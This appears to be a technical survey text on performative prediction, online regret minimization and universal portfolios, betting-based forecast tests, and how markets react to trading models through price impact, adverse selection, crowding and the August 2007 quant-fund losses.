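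The assumption can also fail because people take time to respond. Suppose that the self-defeating coins with ε = −0.1 complete half of their remaining response each month. The ordinary model's error is 0.210 before publication, 0.214 after one month and 0.216 after two, and it approaches 0.218. A tester who checks after one month will find half of the eventual increase. If the forecaster retrains monthly, the data will depend on several past models. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, but a tester still has to decide how long to wait before measuring.

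The convergence guarantee for ordinary retraining also assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo doubt that this holds when people act on a cutoff. They cite a study of Wisconsin schools in which pupils received help if their predicted score fell below a cutoff, and their chances of graduating jumped at that cutoff. The response is certainly abrupt for an individual pupil, but it may still be smooth for the whole district, because a slight change in the model moves only a few pupils across the cutoff unless many have nearly identical scores.

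### Telling the model's effect from ordinary drift

A firm whose data are changing needs to know whether its model is causing the change. Standard drift detectors identify the change but don't separate its possible causes.

Hardt shows that under ideal conditions a firm can measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining. In the self-fulfilling coin example, θ rises by 0.020 and then by 0.002, and dividing the second change by the first gives 0.1, which is ε. But if the coins' original bias rises from 0.20 to 0.21 between the two rounds for an unrelated reason, the second change is 0.012 and the same calculation gives 0.6. Hardt notes that the method fails in this way when the environment drifts.

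An experiment can separate drift caused by a model's predictions from drift with outside causes. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, divide the range of a feature into groups and assign each group a prediction in a checkerboard pattern, ignoring what the model would have predicted. After a set number of cases, they swap the predictions. If predictions are self-fulfilling, cases of a given kind should become more common while they receive the favourable prediction and stop doing so after the swap. There is no reason to expect drift with outside causes to follow the timing of the swaps.

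The method detected feedback well in simulations, especially when each trial lasted longer. But in some settings it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, far above its 1% significance threshold, though often for only one of the two classes. It also became less sensitive when the firm left more cases to its usual model, which most firms would want to do. The method would be hard to use in lending, because a bank would have to approve and reject loans in a checkerboard pattern for months.

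Withholding some forecasts would be less disruptive. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect because nobody acts on them. A forecaster could make predictions for all the coins, publish a random half and compare the outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 72% heads, the forecaster would need about 8,000 flips of the first kind of coin in each half.

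This works only if a forecast published for one case doesn't affect the others. It would underestimate the effect of the navigation app, because drivers who receive no forecast still share the road with those who do.

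## Regret: performance without assuming a distribution

Worst-case, adversarial, strategic and performative risk all average losses over some distribution, even when an opponent chooses it. Regret requires no distribution because it is computed from the cases that actually arrived, as the decision-maker's total loss minus what the best fixed choice would have lost on the same cases. Hannan extended Savage's comparison from single decisions to repeated games in 1957. Savage disliked the word "regret" because it seemed "charged with emotion", according to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019).

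### Following the best choice so far

Suppose a learner plays T rounds. In each round it commits to a choice, an adversary sets the losses, and the learner sees them before the next round. Its external regret is

external regret = Σ loss_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ loss_t(x),

where x_t is the learner's choice in round t and x is one choice for every round. The learner doesn't need a held-out set, because it makes each choice before seeing the outcome. The usual goal is an algorithm whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the adversary does.

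Orabona starts with a guessing game in which the adversary picks a number between 0 and 1 each round, and the learner's loss is the squared distance between its guess and that number. A learner that always guesses the average of the past numbers has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41 over 10,000 rounds. This bound holds even if the future numbers are nothing like the past ones, because the best single guess in hindsight is the average of all the numbers so far, and one more number can't move that average far.

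Following the best choice so far fails when the learner has to pick one of several separate strategies. With two strategies, an adversary who knows the rule can give a loss of 1 to whichever one the learner is about to use and 0 to the other. Over 10,000 rounds the learner loses 10,000, while the better strategy loses at most 5,000. The same attack works against any rule whose choices the adversary can predict, so the learner has to randomize.

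### Exponential weights

The standard solution is the exponential-weights algorithm, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents under the name Hedge:

1. Give each of K strategies a weight of 1.
2. Pick a strategy at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Once the adversary has set a loss between 0 and 1 for every strategy, multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × its loss).
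4. Go back to step 2.

The adversary may know the weights but not the result of the random draw. If η = √(8 ln K / T), the expected regret is at most √((T/2) ln K). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to Freund and Schapire. With 100 strategies and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061, so a loss of 1 cuts a strategy's weight by about 6%. The expected regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 a round, for every sequence of losses.

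The proof bounds the total weight, which starts at K. Each round multiplies the total by at most e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8), so it must shrink a lot if the learner loses a lot. But it can't fall below the weight of the best strategy, which is e^(−η × that strategy's total loss). Together, these bounds show that the regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT/8. A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to abandon bad strategies, while a large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to recent losses. At η = 0.061, each term is about 76.

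A learner that doesn't know T can reduce η as it goes. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a bound of √(T ln K) for this version. In the same example, the bound is 215.

Whether 0.015 a round is small depends on the units. If a round is a trading day, 10,000 rounds take about 40 years. If losses of 0 and 1 stand for daily returns of +5% and −5%, 0.015 is 15 basis points a day, or about 38 percentage points a year. Hardly any strategy has an advantage that big, so a trader would learn almost nothing from the bound. The regret on a particular sequence can be much smaller, though.

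### Cover's universal portfolio

*Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1991) applied the same idea directly to wealth. Its benchmark is the constantly rebalanced portfolio, which trades every day to keep a fixed fraction of its money in each asset. *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* (Orton, 2021) illustrates it with cash and a share whose price halves one day and doubles the next. Holding either one gains nothing over the two days. A portfolio that returns to half cash and half shares each day falls to 3/4 of its value and then rises by half, so it gains one eighth every two days and more than doubles every 12 days.

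Nobody knows the best mix in advance. Cover's algorithm in effect divides the starting money equally among imaginary managers, one for every possible mix, who each keep rebalancing to their own mix. The investor holds the sum of their portfolios, which drifts towards the mixes that have done best because those managers have more money.

The total can't fall far behind the best manager, because managers with similar mixes do almost as well. With two assets, for any α between 0 and 1, a fraction α of the managers hold at least 1 − α times as much of each asset as the best manager does. After T days, each of them has at least (1 − α)^T of the best manager's wealth. Averaging this bound over all values of α gives 1/(T + 1), so after ten years, or 2,520 trading days, the investor is certain to have at least 1/2,521 of the best manager's wealth.

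That is a very weak promise. The benchmark would have to grow 2,521-fold before the investor could be sure of breaking even. Cover and Ordentlich, in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, improved it by giving more of the starting money to managers with extreme mixes. For two assets they guarantee at least 1/(2√(T + 1)) of the benchmark's wealth, about 1/100 after ten years, and Orabona's more exact formula gives 1/89. The guarantees get much worse with more assets:

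| | Uniform version | Cover and Ordentlich |
|---|---|---|
| Two assets, 2,520 days | 1/2,521 | 1/89 |
| Two assets, 6,000 days | 1/6,001 | 1/137 |
| Ten assets, 2,520 days | about 1/10²⁵ | about 1/10¹⁴ |

Cover called the portfolio universal because its growth rate approaches the benchmark's in the long run. But with two assets, it takes about 660 years before even the improved guarantee limits the shortfall to less than one percentage point a year.

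The bounds are weak because they cover extreme markets. The uniform version ends with 1/2,521 of the benchmark's wealth if one asset loses all its value every day for ten years. Cover showed that in calmer markets the gap depends on how much the assets' returns differ. Suppose the daily returns of two shares differ by about two percentage points, and the best mix is half and half. By a rough calculation from his formulas, the uniform version would end the ten years with about 96% of the benchmark's wealth. Even the worst fixed mix would end with about 88%, so learning the best mix would gain little.

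Cover's best-known example used two volatile shares, Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, over 20 years. Stanford University reports that a dollar became $8 in Iroquois and $4 in Kin Ark, while the best rebalanced portfolio would have turned it into $74. Over about 6,000 trading days, the uniform version guarantees one cent of that $74, and the improved version guarantees 54 cents. Cover picked the pair for its volatility, which favours rebalancing, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary shares.

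Trading costs barely change the guarantee. With two assets and a 1% commission on purchases, the method in Orton's survey guarantees 1/2,546 of the benchmark's wealth instead of 1/2,521. However, commission also applies to the benchmark's daily trades, so its wealth may be far lower.

### Would the losses have been the same?

External regret scores the alternatives on the losses that the learner's choices produced. This makes sense if the losses would have been the same whatever the learner did. Cover allowed for a "malicious nature" that sets prices to exploit the portfolio, but his benchmark trades at those same prices, as if nature would have set the same prices against the benchmark and the benchmark's orders would not have moved them.

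The firm has two detectors, one better at catching forged invoices and the other at catching fake password notices. If it always uses the invoice detector, the opponent sends only fake notices, and half get through. The notice detector would have missed only 10% of those messages, so the firm's external regret is 40 percentage points per message. But if the firm had always used the notice detector, the opponent would have sent invoices, and half of those would have got through.

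Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that external regret compares the learner's loss with an impossible alternative, in which the learner makes different choices but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. Suppose one action makes the opponent assign the maximum loss to every choice in the next round. An algorithm that keeps repeating that action will lose as much as possible but have almost no regret, because every alternative appears to lose just as much.

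They proposed policy regret instead. Let loss_t depend on all the learner's choices up to round t. Then

policy regret = Σ loss_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over x of Σ loss_t(x, …, x).

The comparison now includes how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative. The firm's policy regret is zero because either detector would have missed half of the messages. If the opponent ignores the learner's past choices, policy regret and external regret are the same.

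No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who remembers the learner's first move throughout the game. The opponent picks an action that the learner has some probability p of choosing first. If the learner does choose it, every later loss is 1 whatever the learner does, and otherwise every later loss is 0. Over T rounds the learner's expected loss is about pT, but the learner would have lost nothing by always playing a different action. The learner's external regret is still zero, because after the first round every action has the same loss.

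The opponent can do more damage by making every later loss depend only on the learner's first action. With 100 actions, at least one has no more than a 1% chance of being the learner's first choice. If the opponent sets every later loss to 1 unless the learner started with that action, the expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 9,900, because nothing the learner does later can reduce its losses.

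Learning is possible if the opponent's memory is limited to the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues make the learner repeat each choice for a batch of rounds and treat the batch's average loss as the loss from a single round. At the start of a batch, the opponent is still reacting to the previous choice, but after m rounds it responds only to the current one. Their policy regret bound grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for external regret.

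The bound on policy regret is much weaker than the bound on external regret, however. Arora and colleagues assume that the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and an opponent who remembers one round, the learner should change its choice at most once every ten rounds, and its policy regret is at most about 2,000, or 0.2 a round. The external regret bound for the same basic algorithm is 312. With 100 actions, the policy regret bound is more than 13,000, which is useless because the learner can't lose more than 10,000. Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better method could reduce these figures.

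A one-round memory is a good model of some things, such as the penalty for switching actions, but not of a rival who has spent months studying a strategy.

### Stackelberg regret

In strategic classification, each applicant or spammer responds only to the current classifier, so the learner's earlier classifiers don't affect later responses. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) defines a form of policy regret for this case, called Stackelberg regret. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss the best fixed classifier would have had if everyone had responded to that classifier instead.

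The lender with 400 applicants shows the difference. When the cutoff is 600, everyone who starts between 550 and 599 buys enough points to reach exactly 600. On the recorded scores, a cutoff of 601 would reject this group, most of whom will default, and lower the error rate from 30% to about 25%. The lender therefore has external regret for not using 601. But if it had used 601, applicants would have bought one more point, and the error rate would still have been about 30%.

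A lender that kept moving to the cutoff that did best on its latest records would go from 601 to 602 and so on, stopping at about 617. There, half of the people bunched at the cutoff would repay, so rejecting them gains nothing. The lender would have no external regret at either 617, where its error rate is 28.3%, or 650, where it is 25%. Stackelberg regret differs between the two cutoffs, at 3.3 points per applicant for 617 and zero for 650.

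Sometimes a learner can't have low regret of both kinds. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, constructed an example with two filters, here called P and Q, and senders who can alter their messages slightly:

| | Messages written for P | Messages written for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of P | 20% | 90% |
| Error rate of Q | 5% | 25% |

A firm that always uses P has an error rate of 20%, the lowest it can get from a fixed filter. Its external regret is still 15 points per message, because Q would have done better on the same mail. If the firm always uses Q, it has no external regret but a Stackelberg regret of 5 points. An algorithm designed to minimize external regret would therefore learn to use Q, the worse filter.

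To minimize Stackelberg regret, a learner has to work out how people would have responded to classifiers it didn't use. Chen and colleagues' algorithm does this without seeing anyone's original message. If a sender can shift a message's features by at most δ, then whatever classifier the learner had used, the message would have ended up within 2δ of the one that arrived. When every point within that distance lies on the same side of another classifier's boundary, the learner knows how that classifier would have classified the message.

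Randomizing also helps, but only if applicants see the result of the draw before they respond. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, an adversary picks which applicant comes next, and the learner draws its classifier at random. If applicants must respond to the published probabilities before the draw, the adversary can force any learner's regret to grow in proportion to T. If they see the drawn classifier before responding, the regret per round can shrink to zero. The firm with two detectors had to hide its coin flip because its opponent wanted it to fail. Applicants only want approval, so the learner needs to hide the draw only from the adversary who picks them.

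### Testing a forecaster by betting

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability also replaces an assumed distribution with a game. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) describes a game in which Forecaster announces a probability, Skeptic bets against it, and Reality announces the outcome. In the *Defensive forecasting* version, Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake s, which may be negative. If the forecast is p and the outcome y is 1 or 0, Skeptic gains s(y − p). Skeptic may not make a bet that could take this capital below zero. The more Skeptic's capital grows, the stronger the evidence against the forecasts.

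Suppose Forecaster says every day that a share has a 50% chance of rising, and it rises on 550 of 1,000 days. If Skeptic starts with $1 and bets 10% of the current capital on a rise each day at even odds, the $1 becomes about $150. If the forecasts had been right, the chance of ever reaching $150 would have been at most 1 in 150. This limit holds no matter when Skeptic stops, so a tester can check the results every day. Checking that often would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

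Skeptic doesn't know in advance that 10% is the best bet, but can spread the money over all possible fixed bets using Cover and Ordentlich's portfolio. This guarantees at least 1/63 of the best bet's winnings after 1,000 days, or only about $2.40. After 2,000 days with the same share of rises, the best fixed bet would have made about $22,400, and Skeptic would have at least $250. The guarantee is more useful here than in investing because the best bet's winnings grow exponentially when forecasts are consistently wrong, while the guaranteed fraction shrinks only as 1/√T. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) uses a three-asset version of the same bound to detect when data have changed, starting a new portfolio in every round because the change could come at any time.

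Passing a betting test known in advance is as weak a sign of quality as surviving a fixed set of attacks. *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* proves that if Skeptic first announces how the stake will depend on the forecast, and the stake varies continuously with the forecast, Forecaster can prevent Skeptic from ever making money. Forecaster picks a forecast that makes the stake zero or, if there is none, announces 1 when the stake is always positive and 0 when it is always negative. Forecaster needs no knowledge of Reality to do this.

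A betting test also uses the outcomes that actually occur, even if the forecasts influenced them. In the self-fulfilling coin example, nobody can expect to get rich by betting against the stable forecast of 76.7%, but a bettor could get rich by betting against the optimal forecast of 90%, because it is ten points too high. The test measures whether forecasts are accurate, not whether a different forecast would have led to a better result.

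### When the benchmark is poor

If all 100 strategies lose money, a learner with no regret can lose just as much. Cover acknowledged that the case for his method rests almost entirely on accepting the best rebalanced portfolio as a natural goal. He and Ordentlich defend this choice on the grounds that a constantly rebalanced portfolio achieves the best possible growth rate if each day's returns are independent draws from the same distribution. This is an odd defence of a method meant to avoid assuming a distribution, but it shows that the benchmark is demanding in at least some markets.

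A better reply is that the learner can add stronger strategies to the list. With exponential weights, going from 100 strategies to 10,000 raises the regret bound over 10,000 rounds from 152 to only 215. Adding "stay in cash" barely raises the bound and limits how far the learner can fall behind doing nothing.

The benchmark can also change strategy over time. If it may switch up to ten times among the 100 strategies, the learner can treat every possible schedule of switches as a separate strategy. The bound is then about 800 by a rough calculation, or 0.08 a round. Cover and Ordentlich let the benchmark use a different mix for each value of a signal, such as whether prices have recently risen. With two assets and a two-valued signal, their guarantee after ten years falls from 1/100 of the benchmark's wealth to about 1/10,000.

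A benchmark that can change its mix of assets every day is too demanding. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) notes that the regret against it can grow in proportion to T. For example, if a coin flip decides which of two assets becomes worthless each day, a benchmark with perfect foresight loses nothing, while an investor who splits the money equally loses half of it every day.

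A more modest benchmark allows a much stronger guarantee. An investor who splits their money equally between two shares and never trades again will always have at least half as much as if they had put everything in the better one. With Iroquois and Kin Ark, this strategy would have turned $1 into $6.

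## Why financial markets react to the models that trade in them

Cover's portfolio trades at recorded prices, no matter how large the investor's orders are. In a real market, large orders move the price, better-informed traders accept offers that a model should not have made, and rivals copy rules that work. Funds that own the same shares may also have to sell them at the same time. Any of these can make a model that did well in a backtest lose money, even though hardly anyone involved wants it to fail.

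### What an order does to the price

A fund that wants a lot of one share usually splits its order into small pieces and trades them over minutes or days. Studies of many markets have found that the price moves roughly with the square root of the whole order's size:

impact = c × σ × √(Q/V),

where σ is the share's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily return), Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume and c is a constant, often taken to be about 1. An order four times as large therefore moves the price only twice as far.

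Suppose a model correctly predicts that a stock will rise by 30 basis points. The stock has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily trading volume of $100 million, and c is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the trader pays the full impact on every share, although the first pieces of the order would trade at better prices.

| Order | Share of daily volume | Impact (basis points) | Return left (basis points) | Actual profit | Profit at recorded prices |
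|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.25% | 10 | 20 | $500 | $750 |
| $1 million | 1% | 20 | 10 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $2.25 million | 2.25% | 30 | 0 | $0 | $6,750 |
| $4 million | 4% | 40 | −10 | −$4,000 | $12,000 |

Total profit peaks when the trader buys 1% of the day's volume and falls to zero at 2.25%. Performative risk therefore depends on order size as well as on the forecasts. A backtest at recorded prices leaves out the order's own effect on the price, so it would show the largest profit for the largest order, which would lose the most in practice.

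Under this rule, the most profitable order always gives up two thirds of the edge, but the size of that order depends heavily on c. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimated c for Apple shares over 178 trading days and got 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Those values raise the most profitable order in the example from 1% of the day's volume to 2.1% or 8.7%. The Apple data don't identify traders, so the study's grouping of small trades into large orders is a guess. The 8.7% order may also be too large for the rule to apply. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) points out that the rule holds only for small shares of volume and for orders that are neither very fast nor very slow.

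The square root is better established than c. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) lists earlier studies that found exponents of 0.5 in London, 0.6 in the United States and 0.7 in Spain, and its own survey of the Tokyo exchange found values close to 0.5. *Market Impact* (2022) reports that the rule holds even for Bitcoin.

Funds tend to buy shares they expect to rise, so some of the impact in these measurements could be a rise that would have happened anyway. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) argues that the orders themselves cause the impact. Using Tokyo data that identify the traders, it found that the individual pieces of an order already follow a square-root rule once the market has had time to absorb them. If the orders do cause the impact, a trader with worthless forecasts pays for it just like one with good forecasts.

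### Who accepts the offer

Even a trader too small to move the price can lose money to people who know more. In 1985, Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled a market maker who can't tell which customers are informed. Suppose a share is worth either $49.90 or $50.10, with equal probability. One customer in ten knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. If the market maker sells at $50.01, it gains an average of one cent on each sale to an uninformed customer and loses nine cents on each sale to an informed one, so it breaks even. For the same reason, it breaks even when it buys at $49.99. The two-cent gap only covers its losses to informed customers, and if three customers in ten were informed, the gap would have to be six cents.

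Any model that posts an offer and waits for someone to accept it is exposed to what economists call adverse selection. Suppose a model offers to buy at $49.99. Half the time the price then rises to three cents above the offer, and half the time it falls to two cents below. A backtest that assumes someone accepts every offer will show an average profit of half a cent a share. But few people want to sell just before a rise. If sellers accept 40% of the offers made before a rise and 90% of those made before a fall, the model will lose nearly half a cent on each share it buys. The forecasts and prices are the same in both calculations, but in the second, other traders decide which offers become trades.

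Albert Kyle's model, also from 1985, connects this problem to price impact. In the model, orders come from one informed trader and from people who trade for unrelated reasons. Market makers see only the total and move the price in proportion to it, so the informed trader trades less to limit his effect on the price. With a single round of trading, the price moves on average halfway to the share's true value. The Tokyo and Apple data don't fit Kyle's straight-line rule, but his model explains why uninformed orders move prices too, since market makers can't tell them apart from informed ones.

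A trader with no private information can reduce the price impact of an order by making that clear. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, mention "sunshine" trades, which traders announce in advance for this reason. Other traders then have less reason to move their prices against the order.

### Rivals who know the same pattern

If several traders find the same pattern, their combined orders shrink the edge it offers. Suppose N traders know about it, and price impact is proportional to their total orders. If each chooses its most profitable order given the others' orders, the remaining edge is the original edge divided by N + 1. This formula also appears in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (Lee, 2026). An edge of 30 basis points shrinks to 15 with one trader, 10 with two and 3 with nine. Each trader's profit falls faster than the edge because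 each also trades less. With nine traders, each makes one twenty-fifth of what a lone trader would.

In this example the edge never reaches zero. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave a more general reason for this in 1980. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody could recover the cost of research, so people would stop doing it. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough for traders to recover the cost of correcting them. Suppose a lone trader would earn $1 million a year from the pattern, and the necessary data and staff cost each trader $40,000. Nine traders would just break even, and a tenth would push them all into loss. The last 3 basis points would therefore survive, but traders whose research cost more than $40,000 couldn't profit from them.

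### What happens to a pattern after publication

Academic journals provide a natural test, because they publish patterns on a known date. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics of companies, such as size or recent returns, that published studies had used to predict share returns. For each characteristic, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and short-selling the fifth with the lowest. Short-selling means borrowing a share and selling it, hoping to buy it back at a lower price. They compared returns during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

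The average return in the original samples was 58.2 basis points a month. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own past, returns were lower than in the original sample by 15.0 basis points (26%) between the sample's end and publication, and by 33.7 basis points (58%) after publication.

Data mining means searching so many patterns that some look good by luck. It can explain a drop in returns as soon as the original sample ends, because luck doesn't carry over to new data, but it can't explain a further drop at publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop, 26%, as the most that luck could explain, since some investors probably saw drafts before publication. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

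This inference assumes that the patterns would not have weakened without publication. If they were fading anyway, perhaps because trading was getting cheaper, some of the 32 points would not be due to publication. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month. The two drops became 17.9 and 31.0 basis points, so the gap between them shrank from 18.7 basis points to 13.1. The gap remained substantial, but this check removes only changes that all the predictors share.

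Their evidence on who was trading shows changes that luck would not cause. After a predictor was published, trading volume rose in the shares it selects, and short-sellers increasingly targeted those with poor predicted returns. The predictor's returns also moved more closely with those of already published predictors, and less closely with those of predictors still unpublished. Returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, which could be because those predictors attracted the most money or because they had been the luckiest.

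Lee warns that decay alone does not identify crowding, the use of one strategy by too many investors. Chance can produce the same curve, as can changes in risk, volatility, trading costs or the sample. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee had interpreted gaps between a fitted decay curve and actual performance as crowding. The revision includes an example with no traders, in which monthly returns are drawn at random from a bell curve and a month is flagged if the average of the latest 36 returns is negative. The worst tenth of months are 1.6 times as common among flagged months as among the rest, but only because each month's return is part of its own average. The flag gives no warning of future losses, since risk in the following month is no higher than usual. Lee recommends independent data on what investors hold, and cites a study of such data that found evidence inconsistent with crowding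 as a general cause of crashes in momentum strategies, which buy recent winners.

A more recent study gives a bleaker picture of what is left. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published strategies and reported the median monthly return before trading costs, in basis points:

| | All shares | Large shares only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| After 2005 | 19 | 7 |

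The fall from 48 to 7 compares different shares as well as different years, so it doesn't measure decay. Within each column, the fall is 60% for all shares and 73% for large ones. These figures still mix several causes. The early period includes the data in which researchers found the patterns, so luck inflates its figures, and the later period includes the growth of automated trading. Chen and Welch name both publication and trading technology as causes, but their split at 2005 can't separate the two.

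The cause may hardly matter to a fund manager, because a return of seven basis points a month, or about 1% a year, may not cover trading costs. Chen and Welch cite an estimate that even modest costs would come to about 20 basis points a month. After 2005, the strategies' results in large shares also varied almost exactly as they would if every strategy were worthless and the differences were luck. Patterns survived better in small shares, which are expensive to trade, as we would expect if trading costs stop rivals from trading on a pattern until it disappears.

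*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) predicts that AI will make profitable trading patterns decay faster, because systems trained on similar data will find the same patterns. In the paper's model, a pattern's half-life is ln 2 divided by the sum of two monthly decay rates, one natural and one caused by AI trading. With only the natural rate of 0.012, the half-life is 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI and their signals are fairly similar, Meng and Chen calculate a half-life of 18 months, which implies an AI rate of about 0.027.

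This is a theory, and the 18-month figure is not a measurement, since Meng and Chen's empirical section consists of simulations calibrated to real filings. They also cite McLean and Pontiff for a half-life of five to seven years before AI, but that study measured average declines rather than a half-life. The mechanism is plausible, but its speed depends on parameters that nobody has measured well.

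### August 2007

Competition can also make funds fragile, because they hold similar shares and borrow more as their edge shrinks. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. Most were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and short-sold others of equal value, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% in a week.

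Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day, the strategy buys the previous day's losers and short-sells the winners, which makes money when prices reverse. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. A fund with $2 of positions for every $1 of its own money in 1998 would have needed almost $8 in 2006 to earn as much.

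| | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

At 8:1 leverage, a fund with $100 million on Tuesday morning would have had about $75 million by Thursday night. Friday's rebound would have brought it back to $93 million if it had kept all its positions, or to $84 million if it had sold half of them on Thursday night. If it had sold everything, it would have stayed at $75 million. A backtest that assumes constant leverage would show a bad week, but many real funds cut their positions because of their losses or their lenders' limits and missed much of the rebound.

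Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that one or more large funds closed their positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. This pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the ones they had shorted. Those funds then had to cut their own positions, which moved prices further the same way. The funds were similar because they had studied the same historical data, and many used the same commercial risk software.

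In a 2008 paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo used data on individual trades to work out when the selling happened. Portfolios based on standard value measures, such as a company's earnings relative to its share price, had been slipping since July. Selling surged from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and for longer on 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m. They also simulated a crude market maker that traded every five minutes. It had been profitable, but it lost money every trading day from 6 to 13 August, and by far the most on 8 August. They infer that hedge funds acting as market makers, which were free to stop trading, withdrew that day, and that their withdrawal made the remaining sales move prices even more.

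The rebound is the best evidence for this account. If bad news about the companies had caused the losses, there would have been no reason for prices to recover by Friday. The losses were also worst in some groups of medium-sized shares, where such funds could trade most profitably. But Khandani and Lo stress that all the evidence is indirect, and they can't say who sold first or why.

They estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. This figure also needs care, because it relies on their assumption that impact grows with the logarithm of a trade's size. They estimate that impact had risen by half, and under the square-root rule a $5,000 trade would then have matched an earlier trade of only $11,250. The Apple study found that a square root fitted its data much better than a logarithm.

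### An attack that nobody intended

In *Adversarial attacks in statistical arbitrage*, Richard Dewey asks why Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund lost money along with much simpler funds, even though its returns normally had almost no correlation with the well-known factors those funds used. Dewey suggests that a simple fund, reportedly Goldman Sachs's Global Alpha, started selling in mid-July. Medallion's models identified the falling shares as cheap and bought them. Medallion gradually acquired the portfolio the other fund was selling, and lost money as the selling continued.

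Dewey calls this a "non-malicious, yet adversarial" attack and compares it to spammers adding innocent words to a message. In both cases, someone else's actions gave a model inputs it handled badly. Dewey's explanation is plausible because Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy lost money in much the same way, by buying shares that others had to keep selling. But Dewey has no records of Medallion's holdings, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

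The comparison with spam is misleading about motive, because a spammer changes a message to get past the filter and gains when the filter fails. The fund selling in July wanted cash, presumably didn't know what Medallion owned, and would have sold even if Medallion had never existed. Medallion's purchases helped the fund by supporting the price. For Medallion, the first sales were closer to drift than to an attack. The later sales were different because funds were reacting to losses they were causing each other, but they still weren't targeting anyone.

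Still, Dewey's reading suggests a useful stress test. A fund can simulate an adversary that keeps selling whatever the fund has just bought, and see how long its money lasts. Dewey reports that Medallion would have done better if its managers had not cut its positions, but on Thursday night, before the rebound, nobody could be sure that the selling was over.

### Is the market an adversary?

A market maker would lose business if it treated the market as a single opponent, as traders often describe it. If the market maker in the earlier example assumed that every customer was informed, it would have to buy at $49.90 and sell at $50.10. Customers would go elsewhere for better prices, so it would neither make nor lose money. It does better by estimating how many customers are informed and setting its prices accordingly, even though some customers will certainly profit at its expense.

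Most market participants want to make money and don't care whether a particular model fails. Hossain, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition*, model this as a game in which traders buy the same asset over several rounds. Their total demand moves the price, with part of each change permanent and part temporary. Each trader maximizes the value of its own trades minus their cost. The traders make the asset more expensive for each other, but no trader's payoff includes another's loss.

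Some reactions help the trader. Someone who buys a share before rivals discover the same pattern gains when the rivals' orders push up the price. McLean and Pontiff found weak signs of this. Returns fell less after publication for strategies that hold the same shares for a long time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rivals using different strategies can help too. Lee cites research on how trading on several characteristics at once can reduce price-impact costs, since one strategy may be selling what another is buying. On 10 August 2007, traders who bought cheap shares rescued the funds that had kept their positions.

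Even a small trader can lose most of a pattern's return to other traders. In the example with 2% volatility, an order for 0.001% of the day's volume would cost only 0.6 basis points in impact. But if nine large traders know the same pattern, the small trader still finds 3 basis points instead of 30, and the pattern would have faded just as much without its trades. Such a trader needs to predict how other traders will behave, and a test that simulates only the trader's own price impact will miss this problem.

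The word "adversary" fits better when someone studies a particular trader and profits from its weaknesses. A rival who learns that a fund must sell its shares by Friday can sell the same stock on Wednesday and buy it back after the fund's sales have pushed the price down. The rival still only wants a profit, but that profit now depends on the fund getting a worse price.

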